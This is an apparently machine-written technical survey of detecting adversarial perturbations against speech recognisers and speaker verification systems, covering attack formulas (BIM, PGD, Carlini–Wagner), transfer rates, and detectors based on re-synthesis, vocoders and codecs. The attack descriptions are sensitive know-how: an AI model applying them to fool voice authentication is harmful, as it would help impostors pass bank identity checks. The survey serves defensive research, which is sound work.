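# Detecting Adversarial Speech Without Knowing the Attack

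## Adversarial speech and two ways to detect it

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) turns speech into text, which a voice assistant may then act on. Automatic speaker verification (ASV) decides whether a test recording comes from the person who enrolled, and banks use it to check identity over the telephone. Both now rely on neural networks, and an attacker can make either system give a wrong output by adding a small change, computed for that purpose, to a recording. This change is called an adversarial perturbation. Listeners often cannot hear it, or hear only faint noise.

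Genuine speech is any recording, clean or noisy, without such a perturbation. A detector has to separate genuine from adversarial recordings before the system acts on them. Some detectors learn from examples of attacks, while others learn only from genuine speech. Researchers are interested in the second kind largely because a detector trained on attacks can do badly on an attack that was missing from its training data.

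### What the two systems compute

A recogniser receives a recording as a list of numbers called samples, typically 16,000 per second. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, describe how Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech, the recogniser they attacked, processes these samples. It first cuts the recording into 50 frames per second and converts each frame into its frequency content. A neural network then outputs, for every frame, a probability for each letter, for the space and for a blank symbol. Many frame-by-frame sequences stand for the same text, because the recogniser merges repeated characters and then deletes the blanks. For example, "a, a, b, blank, blank, b" becomes "abb". The probability of a sentence is the sum over all sequences that reduce to it, and the recogniser searches for the most probable sentence. Every step from the raw samples to these probabilities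 is differentiable, so an attacker can calculate how a tiny change to any sample would raise or lower the probability of any chosen sentence.

Speaker verification compares two recordings, the enrolled one $x_e$ and the test one $x$. A network compresses each into a vector that describes the voice, and comparing the two vectors gives the similarity score $S(x_e, x)$. If the score reaches a preset threshold $\tau$, the system accepts the speaker. A higher threshold keeps out more impostors but also rejects more rightful users, so researchers often report the equal error rate (EER), the error rate at the threshold where both kinds of error are equally frequent. Wang, Lei and colleagues (2025) trained four verification systems in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection*. These systems were rarely wrong against ordinary impostors, with EERs between 1.03% and 2.08% on VoxCeleb1, a standard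 collection of celebrity voices from YouTube.

### How an attacker computes the perturbation

The most common recipe follows the gradient of the system's output in small steps. Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Robustness of Adversarial Samples Detection for Automatic Speaker Verification*, used a version called the basic iterative method (BIM):

$$x_{n+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big(x_n + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x_n} S(x_e, x_n))\big), \qquad x_0 = x$$

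The gradient $\nabla_{x_n} S$ gives the direction in which to change each number in the recording to raise the similarity score. The attacker moves every number by a fixed step $\alpha$ in that direction. The clip operation then keeps every number within $\epsilon$ of its original value, so the perturbation stays small. After $N$ rounds, the attacker has a recording that sounds like the original but gets a similarity score like the enrolled speaker's. With a negative $\alpha$, the same formula lowers the score, and the system rejects the rightful user.

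Projected gradient descent (PGD) is nearly the same procedure, often with random starting points, and the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step. Wang and colleagues limited the change to 0.01 on a scale where samples run from −1 to 1, and allowed at most 20 steps. Each of their four verification systems still accepted the impostor in 100% of trials when the attacker had computed the perturbation on that system.

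Carlini–Wagner attacks search for the smallest perturbation that succeeds, by minimising its size plus a penalty for failing, instead of fixing a size limit and pushing the output as far as possible. Carlini and Wagner tested this on DeepSpeech with 100 recordings and ten wrong sentences for each. Every attempt produced exactly the chosen sentence, with a perturbation on average 31 decibels quieter than the speech, roughly the difference between the background noise of a quiet room and a person talking. They fed the files directly to the recogniser, with no loudspeaker or microphone in between.

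That experiment is a targeted attack, in which the attacker chooses the output. An untargeted attack only has to make the output wrong. The difference matters for speech recognisers because a misspelt word in a transcript gains an attacker very little. In speaker verification, a targeted attack gets an impostor accepted as one particular person, which is the case that threatens a bank account.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. The formula above needs the gradient, so it is a white-box attack, which requires access to the target model's internals. A black-box attacker has no such access and must either query the system repeatedly or compute the perturbation on a substitute model and hope that it also fools the target. How often a perturbation transfers depends on the models involved. In the 2025 experiments by Wang and colleagues, PGD perturbations computed on a network called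 ECAPA fooled another called RawNet in 72% of trials, while perturbations computed on RawNet fooled ECAPA in only 14.3%. Commercial systems can also be vulnerable. *Comprehensive Survey on Adversarial Examples in Cybersecurity* (2024) cites a black-box attack on Microsoft Azure's speaker verification service that succeeded 70% of the time at the level of single phrases.

Newer recognisers still have this problem, and *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) describes OpenAI's Whisper as highly vulnerable. According to *GhostPrefix* (2026), early attackers had to compute a new perturbation for each recording, whereas later ones use a short universal prefix that can, for example, make Whisper translate when its operator has set it to transcribe. A defender who prepares for earlier attacks may well face a different kind.

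### Hardening, cleaning and detecting

*The defender's perspective on automatic speaker verification* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2023), an overview of the field, sorts the defences into three groups. Hardening, which the overview calls model enhancement, changes the model, usually by adding adversarial recordings to its training data. This requires retraining a working system, and Joshi, Kataria and colleagues (2022) warn in *AdvEst* that the hardened model may still be vulnerable to attack algorithms missing from its training.

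Cleaning, or purification, alters the recording before the model processes it and leaves the model unchanged. To try to destroy the perturbation, the defender can round each sample to a coarser value, add random noise, smooth the waveform, or have a generative model rebuild the speech. The defender cleans every recording, including genuine ones, and the operator cannot learn from cleaning alone whether anyone attacked.

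Detection screens recordings before they reach the system and rejects those that look adversarial. It works with any existing model, and an operator can combine it with hardening and cleaning. Its main drawback is the false alarm rate, the share of genuine recordings that the detector flags as adversarial. Each false alarm turns away a rightful user or makes a voice assistant ignore a command.

### Detectors trained on known attacks

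Wu and colleagues divide detectors by whether the defender needs to know in advance how the attacker makes adversarial recordings. Attack-dependent detectors require this knowledge. The defender generates adversarial recordings with known methods and trains a classifier to distinguish them from genuine ones. Such a classifier can be nearly perfect on the attacks in its training data.

Samizade, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Example Detection by Classification for Deep Speech Recognition*, showed early on that a detector can do well on the type of attack it was trained on and much worse on another. They trained a small convolutional network to detect white-box Carlini–Wagner attacks on DeepSpeech and black-box attacks, computed with a genetic algorithm, on a system that recognises single spoken commands. The network was more than 98% accurate when tested on the type of attack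 it had trained on. Accuracy fell to 82.07% when it was trained on the white-box set and tested on the black-box set, and to 48.76%, no better than chance, the other way round. The two sets also came from different speech collections, one of full sentences and one of single words, so the attack method may not account for the whole drop.

Li and colleagues removed that complication by keeping the speech fixed and changing only the attack. Their detector takes the same type of acoustic features as the verification system it protects. Four convolutional layers look for local irregularities, a pooling layer gathers their mean and spread over the whole recording, and two further layers feed the decision. For each attack setting they made about 4,500 adversarial recordings to go with about 4,500 genuine ones from VoxCeleb1, and they trained on 30 speakers and tested on 10 others. Besides BIM they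 used the Jacobian-based saliency map approach (JSMA), which at each step finds the one feature value with the greatest influence on the similarity score and changes only that. The detector's EERs, for attacks on one verification system, were:

| Detector trained on | Tested on BIM | Tested on JSMA |
|---|---|---|
| BIM | 0.18% | 50.55% |
| JSMA | 10.15% | 0.46% |
| Both | 0.46% | 0.92% |

A detector with an EER of 50% does no better than chance at distinguishing attacked recordings from clean ones, so a classifier that was almost flawless on BIM was useless against JSMA. Wu and colleagues write that the detector could not detect unseen attacks. This is a little too strong, because the detector trained on JSMA kept some of its ability to detect BIM.

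Other changes in the attack usually reduced detection performance less. When the attacker computed BIM perturbations on a different verification system from the one used for the training data, the detector's EER was 6.27% at worst. Detectors trained on small perturbations almost always caught larger ones, but a detector trained on the largest BIM perturbations had an accuracy of only 48.61% on the smallest. The BIM detector had the same accuracy on JSMA, which suggests that in both cases the detector classified nearly every recording as genuine.

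In *Representation Learning to Classify and Detect Adversarial Attacks*, Villalba, Joshi and colleagues (2021) trained a network to identify which attack had been used, not just whether a recording had been attacked. They trained it on genuine speech and eight variants of FGSM, PGD and Carlini–Wagner attacks on a speaker classification system, with randomly varied settings. They also used the network to extract ten numbers from each recording, called an "attack signature", hoping that new attacks would have recognisable signatures too. When the training data included all eight variants, the network's classifications were correct 90.2% of the time.

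They then retrained it without the three Carlini–Wagner variants. When the system had to judge whether two recordings carried the same kind of attack, its EER was roughly 8 to 13% for attacks it had trained on and 37 to 44% for the Carlini–Wagner ones. Another test measured how well it flagged attacks of a type absent from training. Its EER was 19% when every test recording was known to be adversarial and 37.3% when the test also included genuine speech. The paper's abstract reports the 19%, but a defender who already knows that a recording is adversarial does not need a detector. The 37.3% is not a pure measure of detection either, because it also counts confusions between one attack and another, which do not matter to someone who wants to reject them all.

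The same group's follow-up, *AdvEst*, identified the problem more precisely. Joshi and colleagues first estimated the clean speech with a denoising network, subtracted it from the recording, and computed the signature from what remained. This cut the EER for flagging unknown attacks to 9.06% when all the recordings were adversarial. The EER was still 37.99% when genuine speech was included, and they report that unknown attacks are easily confused with genuine speech.

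Later work from the group is more favourable to trained classifiers. In *Unraveling Adversarial Examples against Speaker Identification*, Joshi, Thebaud and colleagues (2024) trained a detector to separate genuine from adversarial recordings, using four attacks on four speaker identification networks, and then repeated the training with one attack left out each time. For three of the four attacks, the detector's EER on the missing attack was between 4.46% and 9.50%, about as good as the 8.89% it achieved when trained on all four. The worst result was on the Carlini–Wagner attack, but its EER of 14.68% and AUC of 0.916 (the probability that a random adversarial recording gets a higher score than a random genuine one) are still far better than chance.

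The 2024 results come from an easy version of the problem, though. FGSM and the two PGD variants are closely related, so leaving one out still leaves similar attacks in the training data. The Carlini–Wagner attack was the only one of its kind in the set, and it was the hardest to detect when left out. All the attacks were untargeted and white-box. The detector also relied on the denoiser from the 2022 work. One version of that denoiser had been trained on every attack in that collection, and if the detector used that version, the missing attack was not entirely new to it. I think the 2024 results show that a trained detector can handle variations on attacks it knows, which fits Li and colleagues' finding that training on both BIM and JSMA works well on both. They provide little evidence about how it would handle a new kind of attack.

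### Learning from genuine speech alone

Wang and colleagues argue that no training set can cover all future attacks. The pattern of a perturbation depends on the target model, that model's data and loss function, and attack settings that vary continuously. An attack-independent detector avoids this problem by using only genuine speech for training and for setting its threshold. Wu and colleagues describe this as anomaly detection. The detector measures some property of a recording and converts it into an inconsistency score, which is high when the recording is unlike genuine speech.

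The approach assumes that genuine speech has properties that perturbed speech lacks. One example in the 2023 overview is stability. Re-synthesising a recording hardly changes its similarity score if the recording is genuine, but changes the score a great deal if it is adversarial. The attack formula gives some reason to expect this. It pushes one model's similarity score past a threshold and limits the size of the perturbation, but it does not require the result to behave like natural speech in any other respect.

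Wu and colleagues write that genuine recordings "always" show such properties, but no one can assume this in advance. Genuine speech varies with microphones, rooms, background noise and compression, and a detector that has learned too narrow a range will raise false alarms on ordinary recordings. Future attacks may also show a property that today's attacks lack, because an adaptive attacker who knows which property the detector measures can add it to the formula as a further goal. Each proposed property therefore needs to be tested separately, on varied genuine speech as well as on attacks.

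## Building a detector from genuine speech alone

To build an attack-independent detector, the defender first chooses a property of genuine speech and a formula for the inconsistency score $d(x)$ of a recording $x$. If the property is stability under re-synthesis, the score can be $d(x) = |s - s'|$, where $s$ and $s'$ are the similarity scores before and after re-synthesis.

The defender then computes $d$ for a collection of genuine recordings $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the calibration set, and decides what false alarm rate $\alpha$ to accept. The threshold $\tau$ is the value that only a share $\alpha$ of the genuine scores exceed:

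$$F(\tau) = \frac{|\{i : d(x_i) > \tau\}|}{n} = \alpha$$

The detector flags every recording that scores above $\tau$. Wu, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Sample Detection for Speaker Verification by Neural Vocoders*, set their thresholds from genuine speech alone. Because no adversarial recordings enter the calculation, the threshold controls only the false alarm rate. The share of attacks that score above it depends on the property being scored, and only a test on attacks can measure it.

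When a detector computes several numbers per recording, the defender can fit a probability distribution to those numbers on genuine speech and use how improbable a new recording's numbers are under that distribution as $d(x)$. *Scalable Ensemble-based Detection Method against Adversarial Attacks for speaker verification* (Wu, Kuo and colleagues, 2023) does this with the changes in similarity score after six different alterations of the recording.

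If the detector contains a trained model, the calibration recordings should be separate from the training recordings. A model tends to fit its own training data unusually well, so the scores on that data would be too low. A threshold set from them would be too low as well, and the detector would raise more false alarms than planned.

### The same rule as a p-value

The defender can also express the rule as a p-value, which gives the new recording's rank among the genuine ones:

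$$p(x) = \frac{1 + |\{i : d(x_i) \ge d(x)\}|}{n+1}$$

The detector flags $x$ when $p(x) \le \alpha$. With 999 calibration recordings and an accepted false alarm rate of 1%, it flags a new recording if at most nine calibration recordings score as high or higher, because $(1+9)/1000 = 0.01$.

*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) explains when this rule's guarantee holds. Suppose the new recording is genuine and comes from the same source as the calibration set. Its score is then equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the joint ranking, so it has a 1% chance of ranking in the top ten of 1,000. Ties can only lower this probability. The guarantee holds for any property and any distribution of scores, but only if new genuine speech resembles the calibration speech. A detector calibrated on quiet interviews, for example, has no such guarantee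 for callers on a noisy street.

Attacks in the calibration set cause the opposite problem. An operator who calibrates on recorded calls may accidentally include some attacks, which will tend to have high scores. According to *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025), this contamination inflates the p-values, so the detector raises fewer false alarms than planned but also misses more attacks. In the worst case, if 1% of the calibration recordings are attacks and they have the highest scores, a 1% threshold falls among their scores and the detector misses most similar attacks.

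### How much genuine speech a threshold needs

The smallest possible p-value is $1/(n+1)$, which a recording gets when it scores higher than the whole calibration set. A defender with 999 recordings therefore cannot obtain a p-value below 0.001. If that defender insists on a false alarm rate of 0.05%, the detector never flags anything, including attacks. *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (2025) gives the exact limits. For genuine speech and continuous scores,

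$$\frac{\lfloor \alpha(n+1) \rfloor}{n+1} \le P(p(x) \le \alpha) \le \alpha$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. The lower limit is zero whenever $\alpha$ is below $1/(n+1)$. The defender could place the threshold somewhere above the highest calibration score, but the data contain no information about how rare genuine scores are up there.

Even for a rate above this limit, Bates and colleagues point out that the guarantee holds only on average over all the calibration sets a defender might have collected, while a real defender has just one. With 999 independent recordings and a 1% target, the true false alarm rate would lie between about 0.5% and 1.7% for 95% of calibration sets. With a 0.1% target, which places the threshold at the highest score, the true rate would exceed 0.2% for about one calibration set in seven. Bates and colleagues also construct stricter p-values whose guarantee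 holds for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%, but these sometimes detect fewer outliers.

These calculations assume independent recordings, which speech collections rarely provide. The VoxCeleb1 test list used in the 2021 vocoder study has 37,720 trials, each a pair of enrolled and test recordings, but *LMD* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that a cleaned version of this list covers only 40 speakers. If one speaker in a thousand has a trait that triggers the detector, such a list will probably not include one. The 2023 ensemble study gives detection rates at a false alarm rate of 0.01% on the VoxCeleb1 trials. That is about four false alarms in 37,720 trials, so the study's figures at a 1% false alarm rate are far better supported.

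A curve fitted to the genuine scores extends beyond the data, so it may seem to avoid this limit. Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026), in *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)*, run a recogniser at three levels of numerical precision and use the disagreement between its transcripts as the inconsistency score. They fit a Gaussian (a bell curve) to the scores of 200 genuine English recordings. For one recogniser, these scores had a mean of 0.17 and a standard deviation of 1.75.

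Disagreement cannot be negative, so a standard deviation ten times the mean suggests that most recordings score zero and a few score very high, unlike a Gaussian. For example, if 99.1% of recordings scored 0 and the rest scored about 18, the mean and standard deviation would match the reported values. A Gaussian threshold meant for 0.1% false alarms would then produce about 0.9%. The Gaussian may work well enough for ranking recordings, but using it to set low false alarm rates means relying on an assumption that looks doubtful here in place of missing data.

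### Detection rate, EER and AUC

Researchers evaluate a finished detector on both genuine and adversarial recordings. The most direct measure is the detection rate at a stated false alarm rate. If $D(\tau)$ is the share of adversarial recordings that score above $\tau$, a result such as "88.6% at 0.1%" means $D(\tau) = 0.886$ at the threshold where the false alarm rate $F(\tau)$ is 0.001.

In this notation, the detector's EER is the error rate at the threshold where $F(\tau) = 1 - D(\tau)$. An EER of 5% means 95% detection at 5% false alarms, but it doesn't determine the detection rate at 0.1% false alarms. The defender also needs adversarial recordings to find the EER threshold, so the EER measures how well genuine and adversarial scores separate, not how well a detector would perform if someone installed it without knowing the attack.

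The AUC does not require choosing a threshold. It is the area under the curve of detection rate against false alarm rate. The curve covers false alarm rates from 0 to 100%, so the range below 1% can contribute at most 0.01 to the area. If 1% of genuine recordings score higher than every attack and the rest score lower than every attack, the AUC is 0.99, but the detector detects no attacks at any false alarm rate below 1%.

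The 2021 vocoder study contains a real example. It compared two versions of Griffin–Lim, an older re-synthesis algorithm, on attacks of medium strength. The first version had a higher AUC than the second, 0.959 against 0.954, but at a 0.1% false alarm rate it detected only 44.72% of the attacks, while the second detected 59.66%. The first version was also worse at the other three false alarm rates in the study, the highest of which was 5%. Its advantage in AUC must come from rates above 5%, where few operators would want to run a detector.

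Researchers studying membership inference, which tries to determine whether a particular record was in a model's training data, have had the same problem. *Membership Inference Attacks for Unseen Classes* (2025) cites the objection that false positive rates above 50% have no practical use but make up more than half of the AUC. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) recommends reporting the detection rate at a fixed low false positive rate, such as 0.1% or 0.001%, and plotting the whole ROC curve on a logarithmic scale so that low rates are visible.

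Many speech papers still rely on the AUC. For detection, Pizarro and colleagues report only AUCs in their 2026 paper, ranging from 0.75 to 0.98 on English speech depending on the recogniser. They report an AUC of 0.92 for the recogniser in the Gaussian example, which is compatible with any detection rate from zero to about 92% at very low false alarm rates. Their English test set had at most 200 genuine recordings, so a single false alarm gives a false alarm rate of at least 0.5%.

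### Why rare attacks require a low false alarm rate

The false alarm rate matters so much because genuine recordings vastly outnumber attacks. Suppose that a bank's verification system handles 100,000 trials, of which 100 are attacks. The detection rates in the following table come from the vocoder study, for attacks of medium strength:

| False alarm rate | Detection rate | Attacks caught | Attacks missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are attacks |
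|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 97.3% | 97 | 3 | 4,995 | 1.9% |
| 0.1% | 88.6% | 89 | 11 | 100 | 47% |

At the 5% setting, the bank turns away nearly 5,000 rightful users to catch 97 attackers, and a member of staff who investigates the flagged trials finds one attack in about 52. The stricter threshold misses eight more attacks but removes 98% of the false alarms. If attacks make up a share $\pi$ of all trials, the share of flags that are attacks is

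$$\frac{\pi D}{\pi D + (1-\pi)F}$$

With only ten attacks among the 100,000 trials, this share falls to about 8% even at the stricter setting.

An operator who screens recordings in batches can more directly control the proportion of flags that are false alarms. Bates and colleagues prove that applying the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to the p-values above keeps this proportion at or below a chosen level $q$ on average. The procedure sorts the $m$ p-values in a batch from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th value is at most $kq/m$, and flags the $k$ recordings with the smallest p-values. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) derives upper bounds on the proportion itself, rather than only on its average.

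These methods still need enough genuine speech. To flag about 100 of 100,000 trials and keep false alarms to at most 10% of those flagged, the operator needs p-values as low as $100 \times 0.1 / 100{,}000 = 0.0001$, which requires at least 9,999 calibration recordings.

### How knowledge of attacks can enter

A method may train only on genuine speech and still depend on attacks, because its settings or threshold may have been chosen using adversarial recordings. The test is whether the defender could have built the same detector without any such recordings.

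A detector most clearly fails to rely on genuine speech alone when its threshold is chosen using adversarial data. In *DistriBlock*, Pizarro, Kolossa and Fischer (2023) measure how uncertain a recogniser is about its output, and their simplest detector fits a Gaussian to genuine speech alone. They note that the defender can also set the threshold on genuine speech. But for their accuracy figures, they looked for a threshold that gave less than 1% false alarms and at least 50% detection on a validation set, and measuring detection requires examples of attacks.

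This detector raised false alarms on an average of 1% of genuine recordings against targeted attacks and 49% against three untargeted attacks. The untargeted attacks were harder to detect, and the requirement of 50% detection presumably pushed the threshold down into the range of genuine scores. A threshold set on genuine speech alone would have given the same false alarm rate whatever the attack. A false alarm rate that changes with the attack is therefore good reason to suspect that the threshold depends on attacks.

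The choice of what to measure can also depend on knowledge of attacks. Akinwande, Speakman and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Audio Adversarial Examples via Anomalous Pattern Detection*, look for unusual activity inside a recogniser and learn the normal range from genuine recordings. In their test of DeepSpeech on read English, the AUC was 0.982 in one layer of the network and 0.038 in another, where attacks nearly always looked *less* unusual than genuine speech. A defender without adversarial recordings would not know which layer to use, or that in some layers a low score is the warning sign. The same layer gave the best result on a second speech collection, which suggests that the choice carries over to new speech, but both tests used the same attack and recogniser.

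The 2023 ensemble study has a milder form of this problem. Wu and colleagues fit their model and set their threshold on genuine speech alone, but first compared how well 13 alterations of the recording exposed BIM attacks. At 1% false alarms, the detection rates ranged from 12.92% to 97.51%. They then built the ensemble from the two most successful families of alteration and tested it on the same kind of attack. The ensemble's 98.63% detection rate at 1% false alarms may therefore be slightly optimistic, and the study does not show whether the same alterations would work best against a different attack.

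*LMD* shows how to make such choices without attacks. One of its simpler detectors masks the highest frequencies of a recording and measures how much the similarity score changes. Chen and colleagues chose how much to mask by running an automatic search on genuine speech. The search rewards masking more of the recording and penalises changes in the similarity score. It selected 79 frequency bands for one verification system and 120 for another. They also used only genuine speech to train their main detector, a neural network that produces the mask, and to choose its final version.

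Hardly any method would pass the strictest form of the test, because researchers often discover a useful property by comparing genuine recordings with attacks. The evaluation can still be fair if they fix every part of the detector before testing it on different kinds of attacks from those that guided the design.

### Comparisons and single-pass measurements

Detectors use two broad classes of properties. Comparisons measure how far two or more outputs for the same recording disagree, and single-pass measurements detect something unusual in the recording itself or in one run of the model.

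A comparison can use two inputs, two models, or a part and the whole:

- **Two inputs:** the defender gives the same model the original recording and an altered copy, for example one that software has re-synthesised, masked or filtered.
- **Two models:** the recording stays the same, and the defender compares the outputs of two different models, or of one model at different numerical precisions.
- **Part and whole:** a recogniser transcribes the beginning of a recording separately, and the defender checks whether the result matches the beginning of the full transcript.

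Single-pass measurements can use the signal, the model's hidden activity or its output probabilities. *On the Detection of Adaptive Adversarial Attacks in Speaker Verification Systems* (Chen, 2022) uses only the signal, with the minimum energy at high frequencies as the inconsistency score. The 2020 study of unusual activity uses hidden layers, and *DistriBlock* uses output probabilities.

Many comparisons need only the similarity score or transcript, so they can protect a model whose internals the defender cannot see. They require at least one additional run of a model, and sometimes many more. In the 2026 experiments by Pizarro and colleagues, comparing three precisions took 0.08 seconds per recording, while an older method that keeps adding noise until the transcript changes took 7.36 seconds. Comparing part of a recording with the whole requires enough speech to divide, and in the same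 experiments it failed on recordings of one or two words.

Single-pass measurements usually take less computation than comparisons, and *DistriBlock* added about 20 milliseconds per recording. Those that use hidden activity or output probabilities need access to the model, while a signal measurement needs only the recording. All of them score a recording relative to other people's speech, so an unusual voice or microphone may raise the score. A comparison uses each recording as its own reference, which should cancel some of these differences, but not all, because re-synthesis or masking may damage some genuine voices more than others.

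## Score changes when speech is re-synthesised or masked

Many attack-independent detectors for speaker verification use the score variation $|s - s'|$ as their inconsistency score, where $s'$ is the similarity score after the defender re-synthesises the test recording or deletes some of its frequencies.

Take an impostor who tries to pass as an enrolled customer. The system accepts similarity scores of 0.30 or more, and the defender has found that only 1% of genuine recordings change by more than 0.10 under re-synthesis. With illustrative scores, the trial might go as follows:

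| Impostor's recording | Score $s$ | Score after re-synthesis $s'$ | Score variation | Verification system, from $s$ | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine (no perturbation) | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.03 | Rejects | Passes |
| Attacked | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.25 | Accepts | Flags |

The attacked recording still scores 0.40 after re-synthesis, which is enough for acceptance, but the drop of 0.25 reveals the attack. An attacker who wants the system to reject a rightful user lowers the score instead, and re-synthesis then tends to raise it. Taking the absolute value of the change accounts for both cases.

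The score of adversarial speech should drop because the attack adjusts thousands of samples together until one network gives the desired score for that exact waveform. Re-synthesis keeps the general character of the voice, which mostly determines a genuine score, but replaces much of the fine detail that the perturbation depends on. The same idea works for recognisers, but they output text, so the defender has to compare transcripts.

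A useful transform therefore has to disturb the perturbation while leaving the scores of genuine speech almost unchanged. These aims conflict because heavier processing destroys more of the perturbation but also more of the voice. Most of the differences between the detectors below come from how well they balance the two.

### Repeated reconstruction of acoustic features

Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness for Speaker Verification by Self-Supervised Learning*, used 2,442 hours of genuine speech to train neural networks to restore damaged speech. The networks worked on acoustic features, 24 numbers for each short frame of the recording. During training, the researchers blanked out random stretches of time or blocks of neighbouring features, or added noise, and the networks learned to predict the undamaged features. This is called self-supervised learning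 because the original recording provides the right answer, so nobody has to label the data.

To test a recording, they pass it through the same network several times in a row and compute a similarity score after each pass. Nine passes give ten scores $s_n$, including the original one. The inconsistency score is the absolute value of a statistical moment of these $N$ scores:

$$m_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}(s_n - \bar{s})^k$$

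where $\bar{s}$ is their mean. With $k=2$ this is the variance. The third moment, which is large when a few scores lie far from the rest on one side, detected all three attacks in the study better than the variance did. One plausible reason is that the first score of an attacked recording stands apart from the nine that follow, while the scores of a genuine recording drift gradually.

Even with the third moment, the detector's EER ranged from 13.6% to 29.9%, depending on the attack and the verification system. The main problem was probably damage to genuine speech. Nine passes raised one verification system's EER on genuine recordings from 8.87% to 14.59%, so genuine scores must have changed considerably too. Placing the detector, set for BIM attacks, in front of this system raised the share of rightful users rejected from 8.87% to 24.24%.

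An attack's effectiveness against a verification system does not reliably predict how easy the attack is to detect. Wu and colleagues also concluded that more effective attacks are easier to detect, but this holds for only one of their two verification systems. On that system, the saliency-map attack JSMA did the most damage and gave the lowest detector EER. On the other, JSMA did the least damage, but the third moment still detected it better than the single-step attack FGSM.

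The attacks in these experiments changed the acoustic features directly. Someone who submits audio to a bank can only change the waveform, and the later detectors were tested on waveform attacks.

### Vocoders

A vocoder turns acoustic features back into a waveform. In the 2021 vocoder study, Wu and colleagues first reduce the recording to a mel spectrogram, which gives the energy in each of 80 frequency bands for successive short frames. The spectrogram doesn't include phase, the position of each sound wave in its cycle, so the vocoder has to generate its own.

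The researchers compared two ways of re-synthesising speech, Griffin–Lim and Parallel WaveGAN. Griffin–Lim estimates the phase by converting back and forth between waveform and spectrogram, here 100 times. It is not trained on speech and lowers the sound quality. Parallel WaveGAN is a neural network that generates all samples in parallel. They trained it for about five days on VoxCeleb1 recordings that did not overlap with the test data. Because it has learned what genuine waveforms look like, it should distort genuine speech less than Griffin–Lim does and produce something close to natural speech even from the features of an attacked recording.

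The target was a verification system with an EER of 2.88% on the 37,720 VoxCeleb1 trials. The researchers attacked it with BIM and let each sample change by at most 5, 10, 15 or 20, apparently in the units of 16-bit audio, where samples reach about 32,768. The AUC of the Parallel WaveGAN detector rose with the size of the attack, from 0.965 at size 5 to 0.999 at size 20. Its detection rates were:

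| False alarm rate | Attack size 5 | Size 10 | Size 15 | Size 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 89.33% | 97.30% | 98.82% | 99.76% |
| 1% | 81.60% | 94.76% | 97.56% | 98.92% |
| 0.5% | 78.21% | 93.25% | 96.78% | 98.30% |
| 0.1% | 68.58% | 88.60% | 93.89% | 96.04% |

Griffin–Lim did worse at every attack size and false alarm rate. At 1% false alarms, the version that starts from a mel spectrogram detected 56.07% of the smallest attacks and 87.98% of the largest.

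The researchers also trained a vocoder with the same architecture on a different speech collection, with more than 600 speakers in six languages. With this vocoder, the method detected 97.96% of large attacks at 1% false alarms, which fits their description of the results as very close to the original's. But for attacks of size 5 at 0.1% false alarms, the detection rate fell from 68.58% to 53.18%. A defender whose callers sound unlike the vocoder's training speech should expect some loss in detection, mainly on the faintest attacks.

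The study includes a brief check of whether the detector merely reacts to noise. With the threshold set for 1% false alarms, the detector flagged 0.97% of recordings with Gaussian noise. The noise therefore did not raise the false alarm rate above its target, although the study does not give the noise level.

### Why a failed repair can still expose an attack

Re-synthesising every recording and using the new score is a poor defence, even though re-synthesis is good at exposing attacks. Attacks of size 10 raised the verification system's EER from 2.88% to 90.57%, and re-synthesis with Parallel WaveGAN lowered it only to 52.20%, which still leaves the system useless. (An EER above 50% means that the attacks reversed most decisions, so that impostors tended to score higher than rightful users.) The same re-synthesis exposed 94.76% of these attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

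In the illustrative trial, cleaning must lower the score from 0.65 to below the acceptance threshold of 0.30. Detection only requires the score to move more than genuine scores normally do, which here means a change of just over 0.10. Detection is therefore much easier and can succeed where cleaning fails, provided that genuine scores stay stable.

Detection depends on re-synthesis changing genuine scores very little. For attacks of size 10, re-synthesis from a mel spectrogram with Griffin–Lim repaired the recordings slightly better than Parallel WaveGAN, with a verification EER of 49.76%. But it also changed genuine scores more, so the detection threshold had to be higher. At 1% false alarms, it detected only 75.04% of the attacks, about 20 percentage points fewer than Parallel WaveGAN.

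Wu and colleagues also tried a Gaussian filter, which smooths the waveform by averaging each sample with its neighbours. Its results showed the opposite trend. At 5% false alarms, it detected 68.57% of attacks of size 5 but only 34.54% of attacks of size 20. They do not explain why, but the most likely explanation is that the strong perturbations survived the smoothing. If an attack pushes a score to 0.90 and the filtered recording still scores 0.85, the variation is only 0.05, and the detector treats the recording as genuine.

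Score variation can therefore miss attacks at both ends of the range. A perturbation can be so slight that it hardly changes the score, or so robust that the transform hardly weakens it. Parallel WaveGAN showed no sign of the second problem for perturbations up to size 20, but other detectors did under the largest attacks in a later study.

### Neural codecs

A neural codec compresses audio for transmission. An encoder turns each short stretch of sound into a vector, and the codec replaces this vector with the nearest entry in a learned list, called a codebook. Further codebooks encode what the previous ones did not capture. A decoder then rebuilds the waveform from the chosen entries. Because the number of entries is limited, the codec discards some detail, which is likely to include a faint perturbation.

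Chen, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Codec-based Adversarial Sample Detection for Speaker Verification*, compared 15 variants of six open-source codecs as transforms for score variation. They again used BIM attacks on an x-vector type of system and the VoxCeleb1 trials. At a 0.1% false alarm rate, the detection rates for attacks of size 10 were:

- **Descript Audio Codec (DAC), three variants:** 91.82% to 95.84%
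- **FunCodec, six variants:** 78.34% to 92.39%
- **SpeechTokenizer:** 75.96%
- **AcademiCodec, three variants:** 52.26% to 53.40%
- **AudioDec:** 53.26%
- **EnCodec:** 14.87%

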